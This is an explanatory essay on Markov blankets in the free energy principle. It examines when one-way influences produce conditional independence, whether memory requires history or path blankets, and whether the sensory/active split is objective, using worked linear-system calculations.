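Aguilera and colleagues warn that both shapes generally lose their blankets when the influences are stronger, unless every influence is symmetric. A ring of four single variables with equal noise and equally strong links is another exception. We can calculate its H exactly, and the entry between E and M is zero at any strength for which the system is stable. However, if we cut the link from A to E and give the other three links a strength of 1, E and M have a covariance of about −0.02 given S and A.

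In the three-variable chain E → B → M, the dependence between E and M given B shrinks quickly as the links weaken. If both links have strength g, the covariance of E and M given B is −g⁴/(16 + 8g²). This is −1/24 at g = 1, as before, but only about −0.000006 at g = 0.1. When influences are weak, the lack of an exact blanket could be impossible to detect in data, but the free energy argument treats the independence as exact.

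### A chain in which S no longer drives M

Early versions of the free energy principle also assumed that there are no solenoidal couplings between the four groups. A solenoidal coupling is a non-zero entry of Q between two variables. Without these couplings between groups, each group's average motion depends only on how the probability changes with that group's own states, which makes it easier to describe the motion as reducing free energy.

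Biehl and colleagues show that combining this assumption with the one-way pattern removes two more influences. If there is no solenoidal coupling between groups, then

J_SM = (Q_SS − Γ_S)H_SM
J_MS = (Q_MM − Γ_M)H_MS.

The factors in brackets are invertible, so each influence is zero exactly when the matching block of H is zero. H is symmetric, so the blocks for opposite directions of influence are either both zero or both nonzero. In the one-way pattern, M has no influence on S, so S has none on M. By the same argument, A has no influence on E.

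The result is the chain E–S–A–M. In a cell with this structure, an occupied receptor could affect an enzyme only by first moving the filaments, and the filaments could affect the surroundings only through the receptors. Biehl and colleagues doubt that S and A should still be called sensory and active states.

Aguilera and colleagues also find that, when influences are weak, removing the solenoidal couplings between groups forces any remaining influences between them to be equal in both directions. This is because Q is then approximately (ς²/2)(C − Cᵀ), so a solenoidal coupling measures how much the influence in one direction exceeds that in the other. With these couplings removed, only processes within a group can keep the system out of equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues think this rules out many living systems, which rely on asymmetric interactions to regulate their exchange of matter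 and energy with their surroundings.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied to an early version of the critique by Biehl, Pollock and Kanai. They regard the chain as a special case, perhaps a common one in simple cell-like systems, where the active states lie beneath the sensory ones. In general, they argue, Q needs to be zero only between the pair {E, S} and the pair {A, M}. It can still couple A with M, and E with S. If H_MS is zero, the influence of S on M is

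J_MS = Q_MA H_AS,

so S can drive M as long as A and M circulate together and S and A are dependent given the rest. They suggest that this kind of circulation is common in animals with brains, for instance in the neural circuits that generate the rhythm of breathing. The vibrating eardrum is their example of circulation between E and S.

A small calculation confirms that this works. Take a symmetric chain with equal noise, in which H has 1 on the diagonal, −1/2 between neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Without solenoidal flow, S has no influence on M. Now add solenoidal couplings Q_MA = Q_ES = 1, with −1 in the mirror-image positions. H doesn't change, so the blanket stays exact, but the influences become:

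| Direct influence | from E | from S | from A | from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on E | −3/2 | 3/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| on S | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| on A | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| on M | 0 | −1/2 | 3/2 | −3/2 |

Every influence that the drift equations allow is present, including the one from S to M.

So the two conditions can hold together without reducing the system to a chain, but only in special cases. With one variable per group and fixed noise, the one-way pattern leaves twelve entries of J free. The form that Friston and colleagues require in their reply has only nine free numbers, seven in H and two in Q. Even without requiring that form, a blanket needs H_EM = 0, which is an extra equation that the twelve entries must satisfy. If we drew the entries from any continuous distribution over stable systems, the probability of an exact blanket would be zero.

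### What the replies accept and what they require

Friston and colleagues agree in the same reply that neither condition implies the other. They say the free energy principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and acknowledge that early versions did not make this explicit. The counterexamples therefore fall outside its scope. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) take a similar position on Aguilera, Millidge and others' analysis of linear systems. They call the results accurate but deny that these undermine the principle.

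This defence keeps the principle consistent but removes one argument that it applies widely. In 2013 Friston inferred that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces are short-range. If short-range forces guarantee only that some influences are missing, someone still has to show that real systems meet the extra condition.

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, state that condition exactly for linear systems. If M has no direct influence on E, then S and A screen off M from E exactly when

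Q_ES H_SM + Q_EA H_AM + Q_EM H_MM = 0.

(This is for one variable per group, and a matching condition applies if E has no influence on M.) The first matrix from Biehl and colleagues fails this test. It has Q_ES = 1/8, Q_EA = −3/8 and Q_EM = 0, so the sum is

(1/8 × 31/85) − (3/8 × 127/255) = −12/85,

which is the entry of H that should have been zero. Since Q_EM is already zero here, ruling out solenoidal coupling between the inside and the outside is not enough. Most of the sum comes from the coupling between E and A.

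If Q has no entries between {E, S} and {A, M}, the one-way pattern implies screening off. The influences of M on E and S are then an invertible matrix times the entries of H that link M to E and S, so if those influences are zero, the entries are zero too. This is the strongest positive result in the exchange, and it holds for groups of any size.

Heins and Da Costa also discuss a broader claim, the sparse coupling conjecture. It states that in a generic class of systems, two variables are independent given all the others if at least one of them has no direct influence on the other:

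J_uv J_vu = 0 implies H_uv = 0.

They verify it for systems in which Q has the form just described. Without some such restriction, it fails with only two variables. Suppose sugar influences a receptor but the receptor doesn't influence the sugar, and damping, link and noise all have strength 1. The covariance between sugar and receptor is then 1/2, and there are no other variables that could account for it. A one-way influence is usually a reason to expect dependence, since a sensor is useful only if its reading depends on what it measures.

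Much of the disagreement about how common blankets are comes down to what one takes as given. If we start by choosing Q and H, a zero in J alongside a non-zero entry in H looks like a coincidence, because several terms have to cancel. This is why Friston and colleagues can treat cancellation as an edge case. But if we start with the influences, as when we write down equations for a cell, Q and H follow from J and Γ. Setting an influence to zero then forces the terms to cancel. In the first matrix from Biehl and colleagues,

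J_EM = 12/85 − 12/85 = 0,

and nobody adjusted anything except the influences.

Starting from the influences seems more natural for a theory presented as deriving blankets from dynamics. We know from physical laws and anatomy which parts of a system act on which others, whereas Q and H describe the resulting statistical behaviour.

Heins and Da Costa argue that exact blankets may still be common in large systems. If most entries of both Q and H are zero, the products in their condition will probably vanish as the number of variables grows. They think this sparsity is plausible when parts of a system interact only with their neighbours, and acknowledge that their argument depends on it.

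However, local influences don't guarantee that Q or H is sparse. In the chain E → B → M with links of strength 1, E and M don't interact directly, but Q_EM is −1/4 and H_EM isn't zero. If we assume that H is sparse, we have already assumed that most pairs of variables are independent given the rest.

Nonlinear systems need another condition, because Q can change with the system's state. Heins and Da Costa find that the conjecture can then fail even for systems of the favourable form. To rule this out, they require the solenoidal coupling between two states to depend only on those two states. For example, the way a filament and an enzyme circulate together could depend on the filament and the enzyme but not on the sugar outside. They expect this locality in spatially extended systems such as groups of cells, but leave checking it to future work.

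### Two models far from equilibrium

Later in 2022, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues, including Heins, tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. For each system, they calculated the conditional mutual information I(M; E | S, A), which is zero only if the blanket screens off M from E.

The first system consists of two copies of the Lorenz model, a chaotic system of three equations. One variable in each copy connects it to the other, and these two variables form the blanket. The influences form a chain, E–S–A–M, the shape that does best in the weakly coupled linear analysis. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million simulations of the pair from random starting points. Given the blanket, M and E shared information when the copies were coupled, and almost none when they weren't. An earlier paper by Friston, Heins and others had found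 a blanket in a Gaussian approximation of this system, but hadn't claimed that the original system had one.

This test could find dependence between M and E even if the blanket screens them off exactly. To estimate the probabilities, the researchers sorted each variable into 25 bins, so they knew the blanket's value only roughly, and conditioning on a rough value can leave some dependence. The uncoupled copies don't control for this, because M and E are independent in them however roughly one measures the blanket.

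The second system avoids the problem because it is small enough to calculate exactly. It is an Ising model, a network of units that are each either up or down. This one has six units and no direct links between the inside and the outside. At each step, one unit updates at random, with probabilities that depend on the units linked to it. When every link is equally strong in both directions, the network reaches equilibrium and the blanket is exact.

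Aguilera and colleagues then drew ten thousand sets of unequal links and measured how far each network was from equilibrium by its entropy production, which is how different the process would look in reverse. Networks with higher entropy production tended to have more dependence between M and E given the blanket, and this was especially clear near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour. This trend is awkward for a theory of living things, which stay far from equilibrium. But both models have only six variables, and the researchers note that larger systems might behave differently.

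### The question that remains

The mathematical question is settled. Heins and Da Costa write that they are in "general agreement" with their critics that influence and conditional independence have no straightforward relationship. A modeller who wants to claim a present-state blanket therefore has to check the zeros in both J and H.

The two sides still dispute how many natural systems would pass both checks. The critics have shown that exact blankets are rare among small systems with freely chosen influences. The defenders have identified a form of Q that guarantees a blanket, but they support its presence in nature with plausible examples, such as breathing rhythms, rather than measurements. Settling the question for a particular cell or brain would require estimating its influences and noise well enough to calculate Q. Some defenders now define the blanket over whole paths, which avoids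 these counterexamples because it doesn't rely on the stationary density.

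## Whether the current sensory and active states suffice or the whole history is needed

A present-state blanket leaves little room for memory. If the current values of S and A screen off M from E, then whatever the inside reveals about the outside must also show up in S and A at that moment. In symbols,

I(M; E) ≤ I(M; S, A),

where I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X and Y share. *Causal blankets* states this bound and credits Nathaniel Virgo with first noticing the problem it raises. An agent can hold an old memory that no current sensation is causing and that is causing no current action, and the bound forbids this.

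Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) develop the objection in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. They argue that there is rarely a reason to expect M and E to be independent given only the current states of S and A, and often a reason to expect that they are not. Under mild assumptions, however, M and E are independent given the whole history of S and A.

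### Unrolling the loop

To see why the present isn't enough, give each variable a time index and let every arrow run from one step to the next. Two of the routes through the resulting network are:

E(t−2) → S(t−1) → M(t)
E(t−2) → E(t−1) → E(t)

The outside state E(t−2) affects the inside state M(t) through the sensory state S(t−1), and it affects the later outside state E(t) through E(t−1). M(t) and E(t) therefore have a common ancestor, and fixing S(t) and the active state A(t) blocks neither route, because neither passes through them. Fixing S(t−1) would block the first route, but longer routes run through S(t−2), S(t−3) and so on. Actions produce the same pattern in the other direction, since M(t−2) affects E(t) through A(t−1) and M(t) through M(t−1).

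In *Memory and Markov Blankets*, Parr, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) use the example of someone who hears a phone number and has to remember it. We can reduce the number to a single bit. E is the result of a fair coin toss and never changes, S shows it once and then goes blank, M stores what S showed, and A does nothing throughout.

| Step | E | S | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the bit | blank | blank |
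| 2 | the bit | the bit | blank |
| 3 | the bit | blank | the bit |
| All later steps | the bit | blank | the bit |

From step 3 onwards, S and A are the same whatever the bit is, so I(M; S, A) is zero. M and E still match, so they share one bit, even given the current S and A, and the bound fails by that full bit. The history of S includes its value at step 2, which determines both E and M, so M and E share no information given the history.

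The agent that listens for a tiger is a less extreme case. Suppose it has heard two sounds, each 85% reliable, and keeps count of them. The current S is only the second sound. The count also reflects the first, so it provides about 0.21 bits of information about the tiger's location beyond what S provides. The count adds nothing if we know both sounds, because we can compute it from them.

In a POMDP, the current sensory and active states normally don't suffice, because what the agent can know about the hidden state depends on every action and observation so far. The belief state can summarize that history, but the sensory and active states need not contain the belief state.

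### Deriving the history blanket

The argument for a history blanket follows from the order in which things influence each other. Let time run in steps, with primes marking the next value, and assume the one-way influence pattern. Assume also that the noise acting on E and S is independent of the noise acting on A and M. The probability of a complete set of paths is then the probability of the starting states multiplied, for every step, by

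p(E′, S′ | E, S, A) × p(A′, M′ | S, A, M).

The first factor never contains M, and the second never contains E. If we collect all the factors of the first kind into a function g and all those of the second kind into a function h, we get

p(paths) = p(E₀, S₀, A₀, M₀) × g(E, S, A) × h(S, A, M),

where the letters inside g and h stand for whole paths. Now suppose that the starting states of E and M are independent given those of S and A. The first term then splits in the same way. Once we fix the paths of S and A, the probability is a product of one function of E's path and another of M's path, which is conditional independence. We can end the paths at any step, so the result covers the present values of M and E given the past of S and A.

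This derivation uses no stationary density and places no conditions on solenoidal flow, so it also applies to the linear systems that lack a present-state blanket. It fails for the coin toss that sets M and E at the same moment, because M and E then share noise. *Causal blankets* has a similar result for any two processes. If their synergy term is zero, their paths are independent given the path of the causal blanket.

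### How far back the record has to go

The assumption about starting states matters. If we start recording the phone number example at step 3, M and E already match and S stays blank, so the history of S screens off nothing, however long we record. An animal born with a fear of snakes raises the same difficulty, because its own senses never carried the information. We would have to include its ancestors' history to account for the fear.

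Didelez (2007) gives a theorem in *Graphical Models for Composable Finite Markov Processes* about when whole histories are independent in continuous-time systems with finitely many states. Niemiro and Rajkowski (2023) point out in *Local Dependence Graphs for Discrete Time Processes* that this theorem overlooks the starting distribution, and they prove a discrete-time version in which the variables start out independent of one another. Pearl's rules for reading independences from a graph then work even when the influences form loops, provided that each variable stands for its whole path. They note that the starting condition can be weakened but not dropped.

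Their theorem guarantees fewer independences when the system starts from its stationary distribution. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path of influence, even on its whole history, no longer ensures that the path is blocked, because the stationary distribution already contains the effects of everything before the recording began.

How much it matters that a record starts late depends on how quickly the influence of the system's earlier states fades. In the chain E → B → M, with links and noise of strength 1, E and M have a covariance of −1/24, or about −0.042, given the present value of B. If the system starts from its stationary density and we record B continuously from then on, the covariance given the record shrinks to about −0.004 after one unit of time and −0.0003 after two. The effect of a late start soon becomes negligible in a system like this, but it never fades in the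 phone number example.

### Why an undivided blanket fails

The derivation depends on splitting the blanket into sensory and active states. If the blanket were a single variable b that both sides influence, each step would contribute a factor p(b′ | E, b, M), which in general we can't split into one factor that depends on E and another that depends on M.

The simplest example uses two fair coins, E and M, tossed independently. Let b be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. E and M share no information unless we know b. If we know that b is 1 and E is heads, then M must be tails. Either coin can be worked out from the other in this way whether b is 0 or 1, so they share one bit given b. As with the knock and the filament, conditioning on a common effect creates dependence between its causes.

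Conditioning on the whole history of b can make E and M more dependent than conditioning on its present value alone. Suppose b reports at every step whether the same two coins match, but gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. One report leaves some doubt about whether they match, and a long series of reports removes it.

This example satisfies the three equations from which Beck and Ramstead derive independent paths. The outside and the inside each depend only on themselves, and the blanket depends on both, with independent noise. Yet the paths of E and M are dependent given the path of b, so those equations don't guarantee a history blanket. The two further gaps that separate sensory from active states are also needed, so that at most one side directly influences each blanket variable.

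When Friston and colleagues derive the path blanket from the four drift equations, they correctly explain that it holds because no drift depends on both internal and external states. Their formula sets a weaker condition, requiring only that the mixed second derivative of the drift with respect to E and M is zero. A blanket variable with a drift of E + M would meet this condition, but if we saw it rise quickly and knew that E was low, we could infer that M was high. The patch of skin that the air cools and the blood warms behaves this way.

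The graph method that Didelez uses includes this argument. Before checking whether C separates two groups of variables, it draws a line between any two variables that influence the same third variable. Didelez remarks that C therefore can't have parents on both sides, which is true if C is a single variable. But if C consists of S and A, E can influence S and M can influence A without the two sides ever sharing an effect.

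The rule that only one side may influence each blanket variable has an exception. A variable with four values could record E and M separately, and conditioning on it would create no dependence between them. But this is really two variables, and separating them restores the split into sensory and active states. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) first defines a boundary as a Markov blanket between processes and then divides it into sensory and active processes. If both sides influence the undivided boundary, it generally isn't a Markov blanket unless it can be separated in this way.

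The reverse inference, from a history blanket to the one-way pattern, is less secure. Friston and colleagues write that, given the starting states, the paths of the inside and outside are conditionally independent "if, and only if" neither directly influences the other. Suppose E is a fresh coin toss at every step, and S and M each copy it one step later. E influences M without going through S, which the pattern forbids. But the history of S contains everything that M has received, so the paths of M and E are independent given the path of S. This example relies on S copying E perfectly, since noise in S would make the two paths conditionally dependent.

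### Memory as a departure from the steady state

Parr and colleagues had already defended the present-state blanket in 2021. They argue that the blanket is a property of the stationary density, which describes a system only once its starting conditions no longer affect the probabilities of its states. When we say that someone has just heard a phone number, we fix a past state of the blanket. Those probabilities then take time to return to their long-run values, and until they do, M and E can depend on each other given the present blanket.

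They illustrate this with a linear system of one internal, one blanket and one external variable, whose stationary density has an exact blanket. They start it as if the blanket state had just been measured precisely, then track the mutual information between M and E given the blanket's current value. It rises from zero, oscillates and fades. It fades faster when they increase the noise and the damping that balances it, and more slowly when the stationary density allows M and E to vary more widely. A similar short-lived dependence appears in a system with discrete states.

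The mathematics is sound, but it describes something different from remembering a phone number. In the simulated system, M and E are independent given the present blanket and become dependent when we also fix a past blanket state. In the phone number example, fixing the past has the opposite effect, removing a dependence between M and E that exists given the present blanket alone.

The simulated system also lacks the one-way influence pattern. It has solenoidal couplings between the blanket and each side, so by the formula J = (Q − Γ)H, M directly influences E, with nonzero coefficient Q_EB H_BM. E influences M similarly. So the simulation doesn't isolate memories that the inside acquired through its senses.

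Memory does not always disappear at a steady state either. Suppose that each day a new coin toss replaces a friend's number with probability 0.01, and that the friend mentions the current number with probability 0.1. M stores the latest number it has heard. This system settles into a stationary distribution, and each memory eventually becomes out of date. But at a random moment in the long run, M and E share about 0.64 bits given the current S, and none given the whole history of S. The current S is not enough because the friend says nothing on most days, and on those days only the memory is informative about the number.

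Parr and colleagues could correctly reply that this system has no present-state blanket and so lies outside their argument. But memory ordinarily works the same way. They conclude that all memory in cognitive systems must involve temporary departures from a Markov blanket, "even if some of those transients persist for many years". A person who remembers things for decades would then spend most of their life without the blanket that is supposed to separate them from their surroundings.

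### What the free energy principle gives up

The path-based version of the free energy principle avoids this problem because a blanket made of whole paths allows memories of any age. But Friston and colleagues derive independence given both the blanket's path and the starting states of the whole system, including E and M. To show that the starting states of E and M are independent given the blanket, they rely on the present-state blanket that the path version was meant to replace.

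In the later paper on path integrals, Friston and colleagues assign each path a probability that depends only on the noise needed to produce it, with no separate term for where the path starts. They represent a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at one moment. For nonlinear systems, their equations for these quantities are accurate only over short times. If a person learned a phone number last year, the learning would fall outside such a period, and the memory of the number would be part of the starting state that the formula leaves out.

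The original argument about inference was that internal states, at each moment, encode a probability distribution over external states. In the path version, each blanket path has a most likely internal path. If no two blanket paths share the same most likely internal path, that internal path determines the probabilities of external paths given the blanket path. Friston and colleagues then describe the internal path as encoding beliefs about external paths.

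This condition is much easier to meet. Consider an agent in the tiger problem whose memory holds only the latest sound. After two sounds from the left, an observer with a recording of that memory could recover both sounds and infer with a probability of about 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. By the path standard, the agent's internal path encodes this belief. But the agent has lost the first sound, and its current memory supports a probability of only 0.85. It has to choose a door using what it remembers now, so it can't use the belief encoded in its path. Showing that an agent really tracks its surroundings would require showing that its current internal state summarises the relevant history, as a belief state does, and a history blanket doesn't guarantee that.

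The path version also explains less about what a system does. In the stationary-density version, a disturbed organism returns to its usual condition because it moves towards more probable states. The path version describes the path of least action, which Friston and colleagues define as the most likely path. This is the motion the system would have without noise. Every system of this kind has such a path, whether or not it returns to any usual condition. Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that this result is "more minimalistic" than the one for stationary densities. They write that it does not specify the form of the motion of the active and internal states, and that it allows a whole class of paths that minimise free energy equally well.

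## Whether the direction of influence is a fact about the system or a choice

The history blanket depends on the one-way influence pattern, so it is no more objective than that pattern. A realist about the split between sensory and active states holds that the system's own behaviour determines the split, while a relativist holds that it depends on whoever describes the system. The dispute mixes up several choices: which side to call the inside, which variables to use for the boundary, how to label boundary states driven by both sides or by neither, how long a time step to use, and which way time runs. Some of these choices are much harder to reconcile with realism than others.

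### Which side is the inside

As the model of two connected neurons showed, exchanging E with M and S with A leaves the form of the four drift equations unchanged, so the equations don't determine which side is the agent.

The same symmetry holds when an agent and an environment take turns exchanging signals. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as a rule that takes a history ending in an observation and gives probabilities for the next action. An environment takes a history ending in an action and gives probabilities for the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

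Abel and colleagues use this to connect two measures. An agent's empowerment is how much its actions can influence what it later observes, and its plasticity is how much its observations can influence what it later does. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. They also suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both measures are above zero. But by their theorem, an environment passes this test whenever the agent in it does, so in the tiger problem, the doors and the tiger would together count as an agent.

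Beck and Ramstead acknowledge the symmetry too. When a blanket splits into sensory and active states, its statistics describe both how the object responds to its surroundings and the "policy" of the surroundings towards the object.

One requirement of the free energy principle does break the symmetry. Friston and colleagues note that their account of inference needs more active states than sensory states, and more internal states than sensory states. Exchanging the two sidesswaps the sensory and active labels, so the other side could meet the requirement only if the states first labeled sensory outnumbered those first labeled active. At most one side can therefore qualify as the thing that infers the other. However, the number of states depends on how finely we describe the system. A person has far more light receptors than muscles, so a person fails the requirement if each muscle is one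 active state. If we count every protein filament in every muscle instead, the active states outnumber the sensory ones.

A realist can accept the symmetry and still hold that the direction of influence is a fact about the system. The same shipment is an export for one country and an import for another, but the goods travel in the same direction either way. Likewise, the outside drives the receptor and the inside doesn't, whichever of them we call the agent.

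### Mixing the boundary's variables

Suppose two electrodes near a sensory neuron S and a motor neuron A record u = S + A and v = S − A. Together, u and v determine S and A, so they screen off the inside from the outside exactly as well as S and A do. But the outside drives S, the inside drives A, and each recording contains both, so neither u nor v is sensory or active.

We can undo the mixing in this example. If E and M each act with strength 1, the rate of change of u contains E + M and that of v contains E − M, so adding the two recordings cancels M and subtracting them cancels E.

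Linear systems have a general rule for when this works. Let b be the list of blanket variables, and let J_bE and J_bM be the matrices of direct effects of E and M on them. Each column of these matrices is the direction in which one external or internal variable pushes the blanket. A weighted sum of blanket variables is sensory if its weights are perpendicular to every column of J_bM, because M then has no direct effect on it. It is active if its weights are perpendicular to every column of J_bE. The blanket can be split if there are enough sensory and active sums to reconstruct b.

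A split exists exactly when the directions in which E can push the blanket and those in which M can push it have only zero in common. If they share a nonzero direction d, movement along d leaves every sensory sum unchanged, since M can cause it, and every active sum unchanged, since E can, so no collection of these sums can reconstruct b. If they share only zero, the sums are always sufficient to reconstruct b.

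The split is unique when the two sets of directions together span the whole blanket. Otherwise, some sum of blanket variables is unaffected by either side, and we can call it sensory or active. (Even a unique split lets us mix sensory variables with one another, and active variables with one another.)

For the two electrodes, E pushes (u, v) along (1, 1) and M pushes it along (1, −1). These directions span the plane, so there is exactly one way to split the blanket into sensory and active states. A blanket with only one variable, such as the temperature of a patch of skin, has no such split if both sides push that variable.

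Splits are easy to find in large blankets. If a blanket has ten variables and each side pushes it in three independent directions chosen at random, a split almost certainly exists, with four dimensions left over to label as we like. With the same number of directions but only five variables, no split is possible. We therefore learn little from finding a split in a system that has many boundary variables but few independent directions of influence.

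The noise in S must also be independent of the noise in A. Suppose the noises in u and v are independent. If they have equal variance, the noises in S and A are independent too. If the noise in v has three times the variance of the noise in u, the noises in S and A have a correlation of −1/2. In the second case, the influences still split correctly, but the history blanket fails because conditioning on S and A links E to M through the correlated noise, just as conditioning on a common effect links its causes.

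A single equation covers both conditions. Assume that the noises in E, b and M are independent of one another. For a linear system, the log probability of a set of paths contains the blanket's noise, squared and weighted by the inverse of its covariance. Multiplying out the square gives only one kind of term that contains both E and M, and it vanishes when

J_bEᵀ Γ_b⁻¹ J_bM = 0,

where Γ_b is the part of Γ that belongs to the blanket. If the starting states are suitable, this equation holds exactly when the history of the undivided blanket screens off M from E. It also holds exactly when some split has independent noise on its two sides. When all the blanket noises are independent and equally strong, it means that E and M push the blanket at right angles.

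The equation gives the same answer whichever blanket coordinates are chosen, which is substantial support for the realist view. Two researchers who use different electrodes may disagree about whether any of their recorded variables is sensory, but if they disagree about whether a split exists, one of them is wrong.

They do have to agree on what belongs to the blanket. If one of them replaces M with M + S, the outside directly drives the new "internal" variable, because that variable contains S. Realists usually reply that some variables correspond to separate physical parts. A drug can block a cell's receptors without touching its filaments, but nobody would look for a drug that acts on their sum. That is a good reason to prefer receptors and filaments as variables, but it comes from biology, not from the definition of a blanket.

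### States that both sides drive, or neither does

A modeller who is willing to invent variables can split even the temperature of the skin. Suppose the air and the blood both push the temperature T:

dT/dt = −T + E + M + noise.

Now write T as the sum of two parts:

dT_S/dt = −T_S + E + noise
dT_A/dt = −T_A + M + noise

If the two noises are independent and add up to the original noise, the sum of T_S and T_A behaves exactly like T. The outside drives only T_S and the inside drives only T_A, so the model has the one-way pattern.

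Splitting the skin's temperature into a sensory part, T_S, and an active part, T_A, is only a change of notation. A thermometer measures only their sum, and we could divide the noise between them in any proportion without changing any measurement. If an experimenter warms the skin by one degree, nothing determines whether T_S or T_A has risen. The realist can therefore insist that a split should use variables that someone could, at least in principle, change separately. By that standard, the skin's temperature can't be split, and this is a fact about the skin.

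The one-way pattern of influence lets us call a blanket state either sensory or active if neither the internal nor the external states influence it. Suppose the width of a pore in a cell's membrane fluctuates at random. The width affects what flows in and out, but nothing on either side affects it. Friston's 2013 rule makes the width active, because it isn't a child of the external states. The rule that Hipólito and colleagues use makes it sensory, because it is a parent of the internal states.

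The label matters in the free energy principle because it determines whether fluctuations in the width are something the cell does (active) or something it observes (sensory). Ten such variables can be labelled in 1,024 ways, and no experiment on which variables influence which could distinguish between these labellings.

A realist would do better to drop the assumption that every boundary state is either sensory or active. A state can be driven by the external side only, the internal side only, both, or neither, and the last two answers are as factual as the first two. The realist can then still claim that the dynamics determine the influences, though not that they always determine a two-way split.

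### The time step

Consider a chain in which the inside drives an active state, which drives the outside:

dM/dt = −M + noise
dA/dt = M − A + noise
dE/dt = A − E + noise

M does not directly influence E. But if we record the system only at intervals of length τ, a change in M can reach A and then E before the next measurement. For a linear system, the matrix exponential e^(Jτ) gives the average effect of each variable on the next recorded values. Here the effect of A on E is τe^(−τ), and the effect of M on E is ½τ²e^(−τ).

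| Interval τ | A on E | M on E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

At the shortest interval, a researcher could reasonably treat the effect of M on E as zero. At an interval of 1, it is half as large as the effect of A. Beyond 2, M appears to influence E more strongly than A does. The shocks that M and E receive over one interval are also correlated, although the equations give them independent noise. With noises of equal strength, the correlation is about 0.002 when τ is 0.1 and 0.085 when τ is 1.

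A realist can answer that the sampled description is just a blurred version of the real one. If we know the sampled effects exactly, we can take the matrix logarithm and divide by τ to recover J, including the zero from M to E. The numbers in the table also describe what happens if we suddenly raise M by 1. A starts to rise at once, at a rate of 1, while E at first has no tendency to move, because only a direct influence changes a variable's slope immediately.

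The logarithm doesn't always have a unique answer, though. Suppose E and M drive each other strongly:

dE/dt = −E + 2πM + noise
dM/dt = −M − 2πE + noise

The pair circulates once per unit of time. If we record it at that same interval, we always see it after a full turn, like a spinning wheel that seems to stand still on film. With equal and independent noises, the recordings are statistically identical to those of two unconnected variables that each decay at rate 1, so we can't recover the influence from them, however many we collect.

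Faster recording solves this problem, but there may be no fastest scale at which to stop. Suppose a muscle lags its nerve by only a hundredth of a second. A model of behaviour over minutes can leave out the muscle and let the nerve drive the outside directly, which makes the nerve the active state. A model of the muscle's chemistry would add steps between nerve and force. Friston and colleagues also treat the division between states and noise as dependent on scale. Their equation of motion assumes that the states change slowly compared with the random fluctuations, and they apply it at each time scale in turn.

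The time scale is a choice, and it can change which states are labelled sensory and which active. Labels assigned at different time scales don't conflict, because whether a nerve affects the outside within a millisecond and whether it does so within a minute are separate questions, and both have answers.

### The direction of time

Playing a film backwards changes the order of its frames but not the frames themselves. In the same way, a system that has settled into its stationary density has exactly the same density when we reverse time. *The entropy production of stationary diffusions* (2022) proves for a broad class of systems that the reversed process is again a diffusion, meaning a process with a drift and random noise, and that it keeps the same density. *Analytical Mechanics in Stochastic Dynamics* (2012) gives a formula for the reversed drift, which in the linear case becomes

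J_reversed = −2ΓH − J.

This is the same as changing the sign of Q in J = (Q − Γ)H, so the solenoidal flow circulates the other way.

Biehl and colleagues provide a convenient system for trying this out, although they built it for another purpose. A drives E with strength 1/2, every variable damps itself with strength 1, and there are no other influences. The noises are independent and equally strong. For E and A, the inverse covariance matrix has 16/17 and 18/17 on the diagonal and −4/17 off it. Putting these numbers into the formula gives the second row below:

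| System | A on E | E on A | Damping of E | Damping of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Time-reversed | −1/34 | 8/17 | 15/17 | 19/17 |
| A only a sensor | 0 | 4/9 | 8/9 | 10/9 |

In the reversed system, the outside drives A with a strength of about 0.47, and A barely affects the outside. The third row is a separate solution of the Lyapunov equation, in which A is purely a sensor. All three systems have the same noise and stationary density, so, as with the sugar receptor, we can't tell from snapshots whether A senses or acts. The definition by nested boundaries, which uses only H, has to give all three systems the same labels.

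A time-stamped recording removes the doubt. In the original system, the covariance between A now and E one unit of time later is 0.28, while the covariance between E now and A one unit later is 0.09. In the reversed system, the two values are swapped.

Some difference of this kind always exists when influences are one-way. According to *Characterising the nonequilibrium stationary states of Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes* (2018), a linear system looks the same forward and backward in time only if JΓ is symmetric. When the noises are independent, this condition rules out one-way influences.

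This source of arbitrariness troubles the realist least, because nobody chooses whether the sugar arrived before the receptor responded. Friston and colleagues write that "time and causality are baked into everything that follows", because they begin with equations in which states cause their own motion. The argument from time reversal therefore counts against any attempt to get the labels from the stationary density alone, but not against defining them by one-way influences.

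### What snapshots can reveal with extra assumptions

Biologists often have only snapshots, because measuring the proteins in a cell usually destroys it. Statisticians have therefore studied when a stationary covariance matrix is enough to recover the influences. In *Identifiability in Continuous Lyapunov Models*, Dettling, Homs and colleagues (2022) explain why the matrix is never enough without further assumptions. For p variables, the Lyapunov equation supplies p(p + 1)/2 constraints on the p² entries of J, so four variables give ten constraints on sixteen entries.

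If we assume the one-way pattern, we still can't determine the influence strengths from snapshots, because the pattern leaves twelve entries free and there are only ten constraints. A result from Dettling and colleagues implies that infinitely many sets of strengths then fit the same snapshots, even if we know the noise and which variable is which.

Their main theorem, however, shows that the snapshots determine every entry of J if the noises are independent and of known strength, and no two variables influence each other in both directions. The ring E → S → M → A → E meets the last condition.

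*Identifiability from Stationary Covariance in Linear SDEs* (Garcez Vicente and Salehkaleybar, 2026) extends the result to some systems with two-way influences. Under its conditions, we could add an influence of S on E to the ring, as when a receptor removes a sugar molecule by binding it, and still recover almost every set of strengths. But both results apply only if we already know which influences are possible.

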